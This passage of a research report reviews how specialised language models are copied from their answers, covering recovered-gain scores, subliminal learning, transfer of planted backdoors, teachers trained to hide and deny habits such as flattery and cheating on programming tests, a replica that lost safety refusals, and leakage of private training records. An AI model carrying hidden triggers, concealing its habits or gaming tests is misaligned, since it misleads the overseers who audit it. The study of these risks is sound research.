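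The figures for Meditron are also hard to reconcile. Jahan and Sun report that it failed to refuse only 7 of the 50 requests (14%). If LLaMA Guard judged 33 of its answers unsafe, at least 26 answers must count as both refusals and unsafe, so at least one of the two measures is giving odd results. The comparison between the replica and its base is more reliable, because the replica did worse on both measures. It failed to refuse 94% of the requests, against 78% for the base.

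Liang and colleagues, who developed LoRD, got the opposite result when they used prompts from two datasets designed for testing safety, with GPT-3.5-turbo as the teacher. On one dataset, the student's toxicity score fell from 14.2 before training to 8.3 after plain distillation and 6.5 after LoRD. So safe behaviour can pass to a copy if the copier's prompts bring it out, but someone who only wants medical answers has no reason to send such prompts.

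### LoRD, task by task

Liang and colleagues also tested copying across a wide range of ordinary tasks. The student, Llama3-8B, learned from only 16 prompts for each translation task and 64 for each of the others. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures on a scale of 0 to 100 how much a text has the same words in the same order as a reference answer. They therefore measure accuracy, not fidelity to the teacher. The last column shows the recovered gain, calculated from the published scores.

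| Task | Base | Plain distillation | LoRD | Teacher | LoRD's recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts into a sentence (E2E NLG) | 35.9 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 51.4 | 92% |
| Words into a sentence (CommonGen) | 21.6 | 35.1 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 90% |
| Database queries (WikiSQL) | 33.2 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 59.7 | 89% |
| Database queries (Spider) | 12.7 | 14.3 | 18.8 | 21.8 | 67% |
| Summaries of online posts (TLDR) | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.0 | 18.4 | 80% |
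| Summaries of chats (SamSum) | 25.5 | 31.0 | 30.2 | 31.6 | 77% |
| Summaries of news (CNN/Daily Mail) | 18.8 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 28.2 | 3% |
| German to English | 35.9 | 57.3 | 58.9 | 65.2 | 78% |
| Czech to English | 34.8 | 52.6 | 53.8 | 60.4 | 74% |
| Finnish to English | 32.0 | 44.9 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 70% |

Liang and colleagues distinguish tasks that need extra knowledge, such as translation and question answering, from tasks where the prompt contains everything the model needs, such as turning a list of facts into a sentence. The results roughly fit this distinction, with LoRD recovering about 90% of the gain on the two sentence-writing tasks and 70% to 78% on translation. They put the shortfall on knowledge tasks at 0 to 3 percentage points, but in their own results the translation replicas are about 5 to 7 points behind the teacher on every measure.

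On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, LoRD raised the student's accuracy from 62.2% to 78.5%, against 82.8% for the teacher, a recovered gain of 79%. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the untuned student scored 39.1% and the teacher 41.4%. The recovered gain there was 74% for LoRD, −43% for plain distillation and 313% for a student trained on the teacher's probabilities. These three figures are not meaningful, because scores varied by 3 to 17 points between runs of the same method, more than the 2.3-point gap between the untuned student and the teacher.

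The news summaries show why it matters to subtract the untuned student's score. Liang and colleagues define fidelity as the student's score divided by the teacher's. On this task, the LoRD student had a BERTScore of 84.3 and the teacher 87.1, a fidelity of 97%. But the untuned student already had 84.2, so LoRD closed about 3% of the gap to the teacher, much the same as in the table.

Even high recovered gains may be weak evidence of what passed from the teacher. Sixteen translated sentences can't teach a model Czech, so the student's Czech was probably already good enough, and the sentences only showed it what kind of answer to give.

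The scores for database queries support this reading. ROUGE-L combines recall, the share of the reference answer that appears in the output, with precision, the share of the output that matches the reference. On WikiSQL, the untuned student had 66% recall and 23% precision, compared with the teacher's 62% and 59%. It was already writing most of the correct query, but with a lot of unwanted text around it. After LoRD, its recall was 56% and its precision 58%, so it had mainly learned to leave out the unwanted text.

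Liang and colleagues trained students with between 125 million and 30 billion weights to translate from Russian and German. The largest student was worse at Russian than a student with 1.3 billion weights was at German. They infer that a student must already know something about the task, for example from reading Russian text, before a teacher's answers can help it much.

The researchers didn't train a student on 16 public human translations. If most of the gain came from learning the form of the answer, such a student would have done about as well as the replica.

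### Code and chest X-rays

*On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an early study of copying programming skills, included that kind of control. The researchers copied three skills from text-davinci-003, a general OpenAI model. Their main student was CodeT5, which has only 220 million weights. For each skill, they built 2,000 to 10,000 queries from one public dataset, sent them to the teacher, and tested the student on another, which the copier supposedly couldn't see.

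The experiment compares three versions of CodeT5: one trained on the teacher's answers, one on the public dataset's own answers to the same questions, and one on the hidden dataset. The scores compare the output with reference answers, and higher is better.

| Skill | Untouched base | Public answers | Teacher's answers (replica) | Hidden dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code from a description | 1.40 | 11.53 | 24.84 | 24.21 |
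| Translating Java into C# | 4.38 | 27.21 | 72.19 | 84.30 |
| Summarising code | 3.84 | 17.25 | 17.72 | 18.95 |

On writing code, the teacher scored 27.51, so the replica recovered 90% of the gain, compared with 39% for the student with public answers. The teacher's answers clearly helped, and the replica did slightly better than the student trained on the hidden dataset. On the stricter measure, the teacher's answers gave the student 79% of what the hidden dataset added for translation, but only 28% for summaries.

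The summaries also show how a replica can score higher than its teacher without being better at the task. The teacher scored 12.90, well below every trained student. For one function, the reference summary was "Patch a resource", but the teacher wrote a full sentence about each step the function took, and the scoring penalised the extra words. The replica's recovered gain on this task is 153%, but the student with public answers gets 148%, so almost none of the replica's gain came from the teacher.

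The results also depended heavily on how the copier queried the teacher. For translation, the replica scored 72.19 when each query included several worked examples and 36.31 when it didn't. Li and colleagues tried three ways of querying and reported whichever scored best on the test itself, which inflates the replica's result a little. The hidden dataset was only a stand-in for private data, because the teacher was a general model that nobody had specialised on that dataset.

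*Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment* (Shen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) used a truly specialised teacher, CheXagent, which has about 8 billion weights and writes reports on chest X-rays. The copier had no medical images, so it sent CheXagent small photographs of everyday things and asked for a radiologist's report on each.

CheXagent wrote the reports anyway, but they were repetitive and few mentioned any disease. The method therefore has a general language model write varied descriptions of healthy and diseased chests. The method then slightly alters the photographs, using the student as a guide, to make the teacher more likely to write reports like those descriptions. Three rounds took 1,500 queries in all.

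Shen and colleagues scored each model's reports by how well the findings, and the relations between them, matched those in the radiologist's report. On one set of X-rays, the untuned student scored 0.7, the replica 15.6 and the teacher 20.7. On another, the scores were 0.3, 19.4 and 26.1. On both sets, the replica recovered about three-quarters of the teacher's gain over the untuned student.

A simpler replica, trained on the reports that CheXagent wrote for unaltered photographs, still recovered 59% and 53%. That is surprisingly high given that its training reports were mostly repetitive and described little disease. Matching the stock phrases of normal reports probably raises the score a lot, though a hospital would care more about the abnormal reports.

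Shen and colleagues also tried a student with the same design as CheXagent, but with general language weights instead of the medically trained ones. This student recovered 90% and 99% of the gain. This is a favourable case, since few copiers would know the teacher's design, but it suggests how much easier copying becomes when they do.

When the teacher was Med-Flamingo, a weaker medical model, the replica scored 17.2 on ROUGE-L and the teacher scored 12.8. But the student had already scored 14.6 before tuning, so the teacher had no advantage on that measure for the replica to recover.

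Shen and colleagues didn't compare their replica with a student trained on public medical data, although one of their two test sets comes with about 369,000 training X-rays and their reports, and the other with about 5,000. Their results show that copying works without medical data, but not whether it works better than training on the public data.

### The 2023 argument about imitation

Doubts about scores like these go back to early 2023, when several groups trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims by training replicas with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers.

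In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best replica's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of general knowledge, factual questions and coding, the replicas did no better than the base models they were built from, and sometimes did worse. Training them on more data didn't help.

The replicas had learned ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. When asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the best replica produced an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but almost everything in its answer was wrong. Crowd workers without expertise could easily miss the errors.

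In the same experiments, Gudibande and colleagues had more success with narrow imitation, which is more relevant to specialised models. They trained replicas on 6,000 generated question-answer pairs of one kind, factual questions about people and things in Wikipedia. These replicas improved greatly over their bases and quickly approached ChatGPT's accuracy. The researchers concluded that copying one specific behaviour is much more feasible than copying everything, and that better base models would help open developers more than further imitation. They also thought that imitation could replace expensive fine-tuning data for anyone with a strong enough base.

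Since then, copiers have had better base models to start from, such as Llama 3 and Qwen3, and training on a teacher's written reasoning has become common. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that students trained this way beat their own baselines in most set-ups, although the training had little effect on three tasks, including one about formal fallacies.

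How much a student gains also depends on what it can already do. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of four sizes, each with the next larger model as its teacher. The smallest student, with 0.6 billion weights, gained 4.3 points on competition maths problems, while the 4-billion one gained nothing and the 8-billion one lost a point. They also tested whether the students, before this training, could finish a correct solution when given part of it. The smallest succeeded 71% of the time and the 4-billion one 92%, so the larger student had less left to learn from correct solutions. These gains came from training on the teacher's full probabilities, which someone copying a closed model wouldn't have.

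The newer experiments also test particular tasks, so they don't overturn the 2023 finding about broad imitation. But that finding gives the owner of a specialised model little reassurance. Someone copying Apex wants one kind of behaviour and may have a base model about as good as Intercom's. Gudibande and colleagues expected imitation to work in those conditions.

### How private the data was

None of these experiments measured what a replica recovers from private training data. Jahan and Sun describe medical models like Meditron as trained on collections such as PubMed abstracts, hospital notes prepared for research and medical question sets. CheXagent comes closest, because its training data included real patients' X-rays and reports from MIMIC-CXR, but that collection omits patients' identities and is available to researchers.

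OpenAI has not published everything that went into ChatGPT, GPT-3.5-turbo or text-davinci-003, so their training may have included private material. But they are general models, and the copiers tested them on public tasks, so the scores don't measure what any private material contributed.

Copying looks easier when the teacher was trained on public data, for two reasons. First, the student's base model may have been trained on the same text, in which case the teacher's answers mostly bring out what the student had already learned. No base model has been trained on Intercom's conversation logs, so a replica of Apex would have to learn anything specific to them from Apex's answers. Second, the copier's prompts tend to come from the same kinds of public sources as the teacher's training data, so they cover it well, whereas someone copying a model trained on private data has to guess what to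 ask.

Both effects suggest that published results overstate how well a copier would recover private facts. The results may be a better guide to how well it would copy habits. If 64 examples can teach a student model the form of a database query, a few thousand may well be enough to teach it a company's tone. Decision rules that depend on rare situations are probably harder to copy, for the same reason that rare patterns are.

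The owner of a private dataset could run the full five-model test, since it has the data and the teacher, but it has little reason to publish the result. Researchers could instead invent a company, create policies and customer conversations that are absent from every base model's training data, and train a teacher on them. They would then know what the private data contained and could check which parts of it reached the replica.

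## Which learned patterns pass to the replica

A model fine-tuned on customer conversations learns several kinds of pattern, and a single score for the replica averages over them. It helps to sort the patterns by how often ordinary conversations elicit them.

| Kind of pattern | Example in customer service | When it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Manner and tone | Restates the problem first, apologises once, keeps sentences short | In almost every answer |
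| Rules for common situations | Asks for the order number before discussing a late parcel | Many times a day |
| Rules or facts for rare situations | Stops all payment reminders when a relative reports that the account holder has died | Perhaps once in 10,000 conversations |
| Behaviour on a trigger | Gives one fixed reply to any message containing the code HERON-7 | Only if someone types the code |

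The last two kinds also differ in whether a student could guess them. The bereavement rule makes sense, so a student with a good base model might do something similar without having seen the teacher do it, but it couldn't guess the reply to an arbitrary code. People who plant such a trigger, called a backdoor, usually also train the model to behave normally without it, so ordinary answers don't reveal it.

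A copier's prompts bring out the teacher's manner every time, but they can easily miss a 1-in-10,000 rule, as the earlier calculation showed. This suggests that patterns lower in the table are harder to copy. The experiments mostly support this, but some patterns reach a student through answers unrelated to those patterns.

### Manner and tone

Manner is probably the easiest kind to copy, because every answer is an example of it. The replicas that Gudibande and colleagues trained picked up ChatGPT's style without its knowledge. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, tested how well a manner survives when each copy teaches the next. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.)

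Researchers fine-tuned open models on examples of one of seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical, gushing tone. Each model then answered open-ended questions about work, health and everyday decisions. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, had it answer questions, and repeated the cycle. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, rated how strongly each generation's answers showed the trait, from 1 to 100.

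Traits mostly held steady or faded over the generations. When each generation of a 4-billion-weight model learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, the mystical tone stayed about equally strong, and in a longer series it lasted for at least 20 generations. With only a few dozen answers, chance played a large part. In one series the superstition grew stronger, but it did not in any of ten repeats with different random seeds. When a trait did grow, the text usually got worse, and the most superstitious model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

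So a few hundred sampled answers can pass on a tone at close to full strength, at least in good conditions. The conditions here were good because every generation started from the same base model as its teacher, and the researchers used open-ended questions that let the traits show. A company's house style is also subtler than a mystical tone, and a replica could lose some of it without a scoring model detecting the loss.

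One training method, direct preference optimization, did strengthen traits reliably when each generation learned to prefer its predecessor's answers to the original model's. The traits kept growing only if each generation continued from its predecessor's weights, and the growth mostly disappeared when every generation started again from the original model. *SODA* similarly trains a student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own first attempts. But a copier doesn't have the teacher's weights, so a replica is more likely to match the teacher's manner than to exaggerate it.

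### Skills and facts that nobody asked about

A copier who wants Apex's rules for late parcels can ask the teacher about late parcels. A harder test is whether, when the prompts are about other subjects, the student still picks up anything the teacher learned.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, fine-tuned teachers on multiple-choice questions from one of two public tests, GPQA (graduate-level science) or ARC-Challenge (school science). The teachers then generated unrelated training material by answering 3,000 general questions from Dolly, a public collection, and producing 3,000 sequences of numbers. None of this material contained a test question. For each kind of material, some students learned from the sampled text and others from the teacher's probabilities, which made four channels.

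The scores below are for students trained on sampled Dolly answers, which are closest to what someone copying a closed model would have. Each student started from the same base model as its teacher. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

| Test | Model | Base | Student | Teacher | Recovered gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 24.2% | 27.3% | 56.6% | 9% |
| GPQA | Gemma-4B | 29.3% | 35.9% | 64.7% | 19% |
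| ARC-Challenge | Qwen3-1.7B | 73.7% | 78.0% | 80.6% | 62% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-4B | 89.4% | 90.2% | 88.6% | None to recover |

Training on the teacher's probabilities added little over training on its text alone. The average gain on GPQA across all four students, including two smaller ones, was 4.81 points either way. Students trained on number sequences did somewhat worse than those trained on Dolly answers. From sampled numbers, Qwen3-1.7B recovered 9% on GPQA and 44% on ARC-Challenge, and Gemma-4B recovered 6% on GPQA.

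The GPQA teachers trained on 448 questions that included all 198 of the test questions, so much of their lead over the base models is memorised answers. The ARC teachers trained on separate questions, so their lead is a real improvement at the task. The results are too uncertain to show whether skills pass more easily than memorised facts. On GPQA, Qwen's 3-point gain is about six questions, and the standard error of a single score on 198 questions is also about 3 points. On ARC-Challenge, the teacher led its base by only 6.9 points, so a 2-point change in the student's score would move the recovered gain by 29 percentage points. Most of the results also come from a single training run.

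The Gemma teacher for ARC-Challenge did slightly worse than its own base, so there was no gain for a student to recover. The formula gives −91% for a student that beat both. Mansurov and colleagues also chose each teacher's best version by its score on the test, which raises the teacher's score and makes the students' recovered gains look slightly lower.

Training on any decent text might improve a small model a little, so as a control the researchers also trained a smaller student, Qwen3-0.6B, on material from an ordinary Qwen3-1.7B that had never trained on either test. The comparison below uses only sampled text.

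| Test | Material | Student's base | With ordinary teacher | With test-trained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Dolly answers | 26.3% | 26.3% | 31.3% |
| GPQA | Numbers | 26.3% | 28.3% | 29.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly answers | 50.0% | 49.2% | 57.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Numbers | 50.0% | 47.4% | 56.3% |

On ARC-Challenge, the gain clearly depended on the teacher's extra training. On GPQA, it also did for students trained on Dolly answers, but the two teachers' students differed by only three questions when trained on numbers. The researchers didn't run this control for the larger models, so it is unknown how much of the 9%, 19% and 62% an ordinary teacher would have produced.

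### Behaviour on a trigger

Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger. The four triggers were the made-up word BadMagic, two random numbers, and a set of common words ("name", "difference" and "many") scattered through the prompt. The teachers refused 98.5% to 100% of the time when the trigger was present.

The backdoor didn't pass to students that learned from sampled text. They refused 1.7% of the triggered requests on average, slightly less than untrained base models, which refused 2.2%. The teacher's answers to ordinary prompts look like any normal model's answers, so the students couldn't learn the backdoor from them. The Meditron replica probably lost its caution for much the same reason.

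Students that saw probabilities did much worse from a safety point of view. After learning from the teacher's probabilities on Dolly answers, Gemma-4B refused 85.5% of the requests containing the common words, and Qwen3-1.7B refused 69%. Each of those words probably made the teacher slightly more likely to refuse, even without the others. Such a slight increase is visible in the probabilities but almost never in a sampled answer.

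These students inherited the teachers' policy of refusing, but none ever repeated the exact words the teachers had always used. Some made up reasons, such as that BadMagic isn't valid in SQL, a database language. Someone testing such a student could easily mistake the refusals for ordinary error checking.

### Subliminal learning

The number sequences in that study come from an experiment Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a teacher model in its system prompt, the standing instruction that comes before a conversation, that it loved owls. They then had it continue lists of random-looking numbers and threw away every reply that contained anything else. Next, they trained a student built from the same base model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about owls. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named owls much more often than it had before training.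 They called this subliminal learning.

Transfer largely failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that a preference for owls did not pass from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. This suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden code for "owl", since any student should have been able to learn one.

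A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows how the starting point can matter. Suppose the model's tendency to name owls depends on *a* alone, and the numbers it writes depend on *a* + 2*b*. Training the teacher to favour owls raises *a* by 1, so *a* + 2*b* also rises by 1 without any training on numbers. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and learns to match its numbers has to raise *a* + 2*b*. Gradient descent, the usual training rule, changes each weight in proportion to its influence on the output, so a small step might raise *a* by 0.1 and *b* by 0.2. Because *a* has risen, the student is also more likely to name owls.

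If the student has a different base, in which the numbers depend on 2*b* − *a*, the same training raises *b* by 0.2 and lowers *a* by 0.1. This makes the student less likely to name owls.

The general argument has the same shape. Let Δ be the teacher's change in weights from the shared starting point. Let *J* be the table that shows how much each output on the unrelated prompts changes when each weight changes slightly. Near the starting point, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about *J*Δ. One step of gradient descent with step size η, which reduces the squared difference, changes the student's weights by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

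Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. It moves the student towards that change unless the change has no effect on the unrelated outputs. If Δ was one small step that made the teacher better at some task, the student's step makes the student better at that task too. A student with a different base has a different *J*, so the formula no longer contains a square and the guarantee no longer holds.

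*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher network that recognises handwritten digits and has a second set of outputs that play no part in the task. A student trained only on those second outputs, for images of random noise, still learns to recognise digits far better than chance.

The argument covers one small training step, but real fine-tuning takes thousands. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as local, with no guarantee once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Training on sampled text weakens the effect further because every sample adds noise, though on average it still pushes the student in the right direction.

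### Where the signal is

Two later accounts try to explain what in the numbers carries the preference. The first concerns divergence tokens, the few places in a sequence where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. After 412, for example, a teacher that favours owls might most often write 533 and one that favours cats 518, while they agree almost everywhere else. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that students trained only on these tokens still acquire the preference, and that leaving the tokens out weakens it. It also reports that in text from a model that favoured owls, five tokens per sequence accounted for about 67% of the total difference in likelihood that the preference made.

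Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a few numbers produce a liking for owls. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour in one direction when added to its internal activations. They argue that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector.

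Their tests support this well for simple preferences. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, students learned almost nothing, even though the instruction was still there. When they replaced the instruction with the vector, students acquired the preference. Cancelling the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the acquired behaviour. The account also predicts which preferences pass. Of 16 animals tested with a Qwen model, steering had no effect for four, and none of those four passed to a student.

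This also explains why the base model matters. The vector for owls affects what a model says about animals, and as a side effect it shifts which numbers the model chooses. The side effects depend on how a particular model stores its concepts. When Blank and colleagues added an owl-like vector to a Qwen model, it became better at predicting the numbers of a similarly biased Qwen. OLMo, a model from another developer, got worse at predicting those numbers when they added its own owl-like vector.

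### How much can pass this way

A favourite animal is trivial to learn, and an instruction or a steering vector can easily produce it. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether harder patterns also pass to a student. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 35 billion weights to count letters in a list of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 95.2%. The tuned model then answered 11,000 general instructions that had nothing to do with counting or spelling. A student from the same base model, trained only on the text of those answers, reached 59.8%, recovering 48% of the tuned model's gain. A student trained on the untuned model's answers scored 26.6%.

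Nemotron, a model from a different developer, did not improve at counting after training on the same kind of data. It scored 9.5%, compared with 9.8% before. It could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

The student reached 48% under favourable settings, with LoRA limited to the parts of the model that compute attention in both teacher and student. With LoRA on all the usual layers, it reached 44.1%, a recovered gain of 24%. The student could also already count letters a little. Dubiński and colleagues also tested a skill that was entirely new to the student, predicting the output of a small random neural network. After training on sampled text unrelated to that skill, the student scored no better than always giving the average answer. It did learn to answer in the right form, with four whole numbers separated by commas, which the untuned model had managed only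 0.1% of the time.

Steering vectors don't fully account for these skills. The best vector the researchers could find for letter counting scored 48.8%, lower than the student. On questions where the correct count was higher than any in the training data, the vector scored 0% and the student scored 11.1%.

Dubiński and colleagues also passed a backdoor from teacher to student. Their teacher answered in French whenever the prompt contained a female name, and in English otherwise. Students that learned from its probabilities on 90,000 number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of female names and never for male ones. A student trained only on sampled text also learned the backdoor, but its training used 4.5 million sequences, and it first answered in French after about 3.4 million. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17% and had fallen to 8.5% by the end of training. This qualifies the near-zero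 result of Mansurov and colleagues, whose students saw only 3,000 sequences. A conditional behaviour can pass through sampled text that never shows it, but the number of sequences involved would be a noticeable expense for a copier who pays for each answer.

The effect also depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) that it disappears when training changes all the weights, and that with LoRA it is strongest at middling ranks. The rank is the width of LoRA's thin matrices, 16 in the earlier example. They also found the effect fragile. A Qwen student that had learned to favour wolves named them 50.4% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

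*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the first of these claims. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it separately for each rank, the lowest ranks gave the strongest effect. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats, a student named cats 87% of the time with rank 1 and 3% with full fine-tuning. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. Feng and colleagues suggest that restricting the training, or giving it more varied data, favours simple solutions, and that learning a single preference behind all the numbers is simpler than memorising them.

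This makes the number-sequence results in *Selective Transfer* look odd. Mansurov and colleagues used full fine-tuning on 3,000 sequences, a setup in which Feng and colleagues would expect almost nothing to pass. Their 0.6-billion-weight student even gained from a teacher of a different size, which can't share its weights. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones in the same family, so the student and teacher may be related closely enough for patterns to pass. Or the gains may come from something simpler, such as a change in how the student handles multiple-choice questions. More runs would help to decide between these explanations.

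Copiers often use LoRA because it takes little compute, as Jahan and Sun did with Meditron. If Feng and colleagues are right, replicas made with LoRA are also the most likely to pick up traits that the answers don't show.

### Models trained to keep a secret

The closest thing to a test of rare patterns comes from safety research. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a copy would reveal its teacher's hidden habits. The study used 14 versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B. Other researchers had given each version a habit, such as flattering users, favouring Russia in policy discussions or cheating on programming tests, and had then trained it to deny the habit when asked.

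The researchers trained the original Llama-3.3-70B on each teacher's answers to general instructions, using the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step. They then asked teachers and students 50 questions such as "What makes you different from other AI assistants?" When the system prompt pressed the models to be direct, the teachers admitted the habit 22% of the time and the students 65%. The rates were 4% for teachers and 16% for students with one milder system prompt, and 7% and 40% with another. These are each student's best results from any point in training, but the conclusion didn't depend on that choice.

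A control with a teacher that had no hidden habit produced almost no admissions for 12 of the 14 habits. The other two were vague enough that the untrained model sometimes claimed to have them.

Flattery appeared in over 80% of the training answers, while unusually positive feedback for staff of the AI company Anthropic appeared in about 0.01%. Students admitted the common habits more often, but removing every answer that displayed a given habit made no significant difference, even for students that learned from sampled text alone. One teacher's habit was to become peppier as a conversation went on, which couldn't appear in the data because every training example was a single question and answer. Its students still described the habit correctly over 80% of the time.

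The study measured only whether the student admits to a habit, which doesn't show that it has one. It also provides little evidence about whether the student learns rare facts. For example, a student that reports becoming more upbeat over time hasn't necessarily learned what to do when a customer's relative dies.

The gap between the teachers' and students' rates suggests a habit passes more easily than the later training that hides it. For several habits, the student's admission rate rose during training and then fell, as if it had learned the habit first and the denial afterwards. A copier who trains only briefly may therefore get a model's tendencies without the restraints its owner added last. Results were much weaker when teachers had learned denial by a different, reward-based method, at 0.3% for teachers and 7% for students. Prasanna and colleagues think those teachers had partly lost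 the ability to describe their own habits, but they can't rule out that the denial itself passed more strongly.

Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller student from a different base, was trained on the same answers but admitted the habits only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers did. The student's starting model didn't have to match the teacher's exactly, though. Llama-3.1-70B has the same pretrained weights as Llama-3.3-70B but different final training, and it admitted the habits 63% of the time, nearly as often as the exact match (65%). This agrees with the theory, which, according to *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026), requires only that the student start close enough to the teacher.

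Simple preferences can sometimes pass between unrelated models. In a second experiment, Prasanna and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B on the answers of a Qwen model with a favourite animal, after removing every answer that mentioned the animal. The student named the animal 34% of the time. Feng and colleagues report that answers in ordinary language can keep faint traces of a preference that careful readers can often spot. These traces may explain such cases without subliminal learning.

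In the same experiment, a student could learn a useful skill while picking up little of the teacher's hidden trait. The Qwen teacher was also better at maths, and its answers included worked solutions. The researchers kept the total training fixed but used 1,000 different answers 16 times each instead of 16,000 answers once each. The student's preference for the animal fell from 34% to 2%, but its maths improved just as much. Written solutions teach maths directly, so a modest number is enough, whereas a hidden preference appears only as a slight bias across many varied answers.

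### When owner and copier start from the same open model

If a copier starts from the same open base model as the owner, training on any of the teacher's answers moves the student slightly towards the fine-tuned teacher, whatever the answer is about. In the letter-counting experiment, this effect gave a student with the same base a quarter to a half of the teacher's gain, and gave a student with a different base no gain.

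Coverage should therefore matter less than the earlier arithmetic implies, at least for broad habits and for skills the base model already partly has. Answers about refunds may teach the replica some of how Apex deals with a locked account, but they are unlikely to teach it the name of the team that handles bereavements. The base model doesn't contain specific facts like that, and the attempt to pass on an entirely new skill through unrelated sampled text failed.

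The copier also can't choose which patterns the replica learns. Answers to prompts about parcels might pass on a bias that the owner never noticed or, given enough answers, a backdoor that somebody planted in the original model's training data. Removing suspicious answers from the replica's training data wouldn't reliably prevent this, because models trained on the filtered datasets in these experiments still picked up the traits.

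This gives Intercom another reason not to name its base model, though the protection is only partial. Llama-3.1-70B did almost as well as the exact match, so a copier may only need to find the right family of models. There are also few open models with hundreds of billions of weights.

A copier that starts from the wrong base model has to rely on the content of the answers. That is enough to learn Apex's tone and the rules that come up often, provided the prompts include the situations in which Apex applies those rules. To learn a rare rule, the copier has to ask a question that triggers it.

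## Whether private training records come out

Suppose a support company's logs hold 6,000 conversations about parcels sent to an old address. In one of them, a customer explains that she has left her husband and names the street she has moved to. A model fine-tuned on the logs may learn to confirm the address before sending a replacement. It would learn this just as well without her conversation, because the other 5,999 follow the same rule. It may also memorise her message, which it could learn only from her conversation.

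A general pattern in the training data passes to a replica fairly easily if the copier's prompts bring it out. An individual's message can leak to different degrees. The model may reproduce it word for word or paraphrase it. Or it may only assign it a slightly higher probability than a similar message it never trained on, which can be enough for membership inference, meaning working out whether the message was in the training data. This is useful only to someone who already has the message, but it can still do harm. If the model belongs to a debt-advice line, evidence that someone's letter was in the training data is evidence that they asked for help.

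A copier could obtain a private training record if the replica learned it from the teacher or if the teacher's answers contained it.

### What a student inherits

Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, fine-tuned a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million passages of web text. They then trained two models from the same family, each with 1.4 billion weights. The student learned from the teacher's probabilities on those passages, and the baseline learned from the passages directly. The researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of every passage and counted the passage as memorised if the model's most likely continuation matched the next 50 tokens exactly.

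The teacher had memorised 0.33% of the passages, the baseline 0.17% and the student 0.07%. Nearly all of the student's memorised passages (676 of 706) had also been memorised by both the teacher and the baseline. These were mostly predictable, repetitive texts that a small model picks up anyway. The 1,955 passages that the teacher had memorised and the baseline hadn't are a better test of inheritance, and the student reproduced 18 of them (0.9%).

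Borkar and colleagues attribute the low rate to the difference in training. Direct training pushes a small model to give the exact next word a high probability, even in a passage too complex for it. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities can keep its own probabilities spread over several words where it can't match the teacher.

Someone copying a closed model has only its text, so the paper's test of sequence distillation is more relevant. The researchers gave the teacher the first 50 tokens of each passage, kept the 206 tokens it wrote, and trained a student on the result. This student also memorised 0.07% of the passages overall. But it inherited 50 of the 1,955 teacher-only passages, which is only 2.6% but, according to the paper, a 2.7-times increase over logit distillation.

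The student's poor memory doesn't protect the records, though. The researchers collected the teacher's text in the same way as they tested its memory, so whenever the teacher had memorised a passage, the next 50 tokens went word for word into the student's training data. This must have happened with about 3,300 passages. The student failed to learn most of them, but anyone who collected the answers would still have them. A copier looking for private records would do better to search the teacher's answers than to question the replica.

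The base model also matters. Three model families trained on the same million passages had no memorised passages in common. A replica built on a different family from the teacher's might therefore inherit even less of what the teacher memorised, although the main experiments used students from the same family as their teachers.

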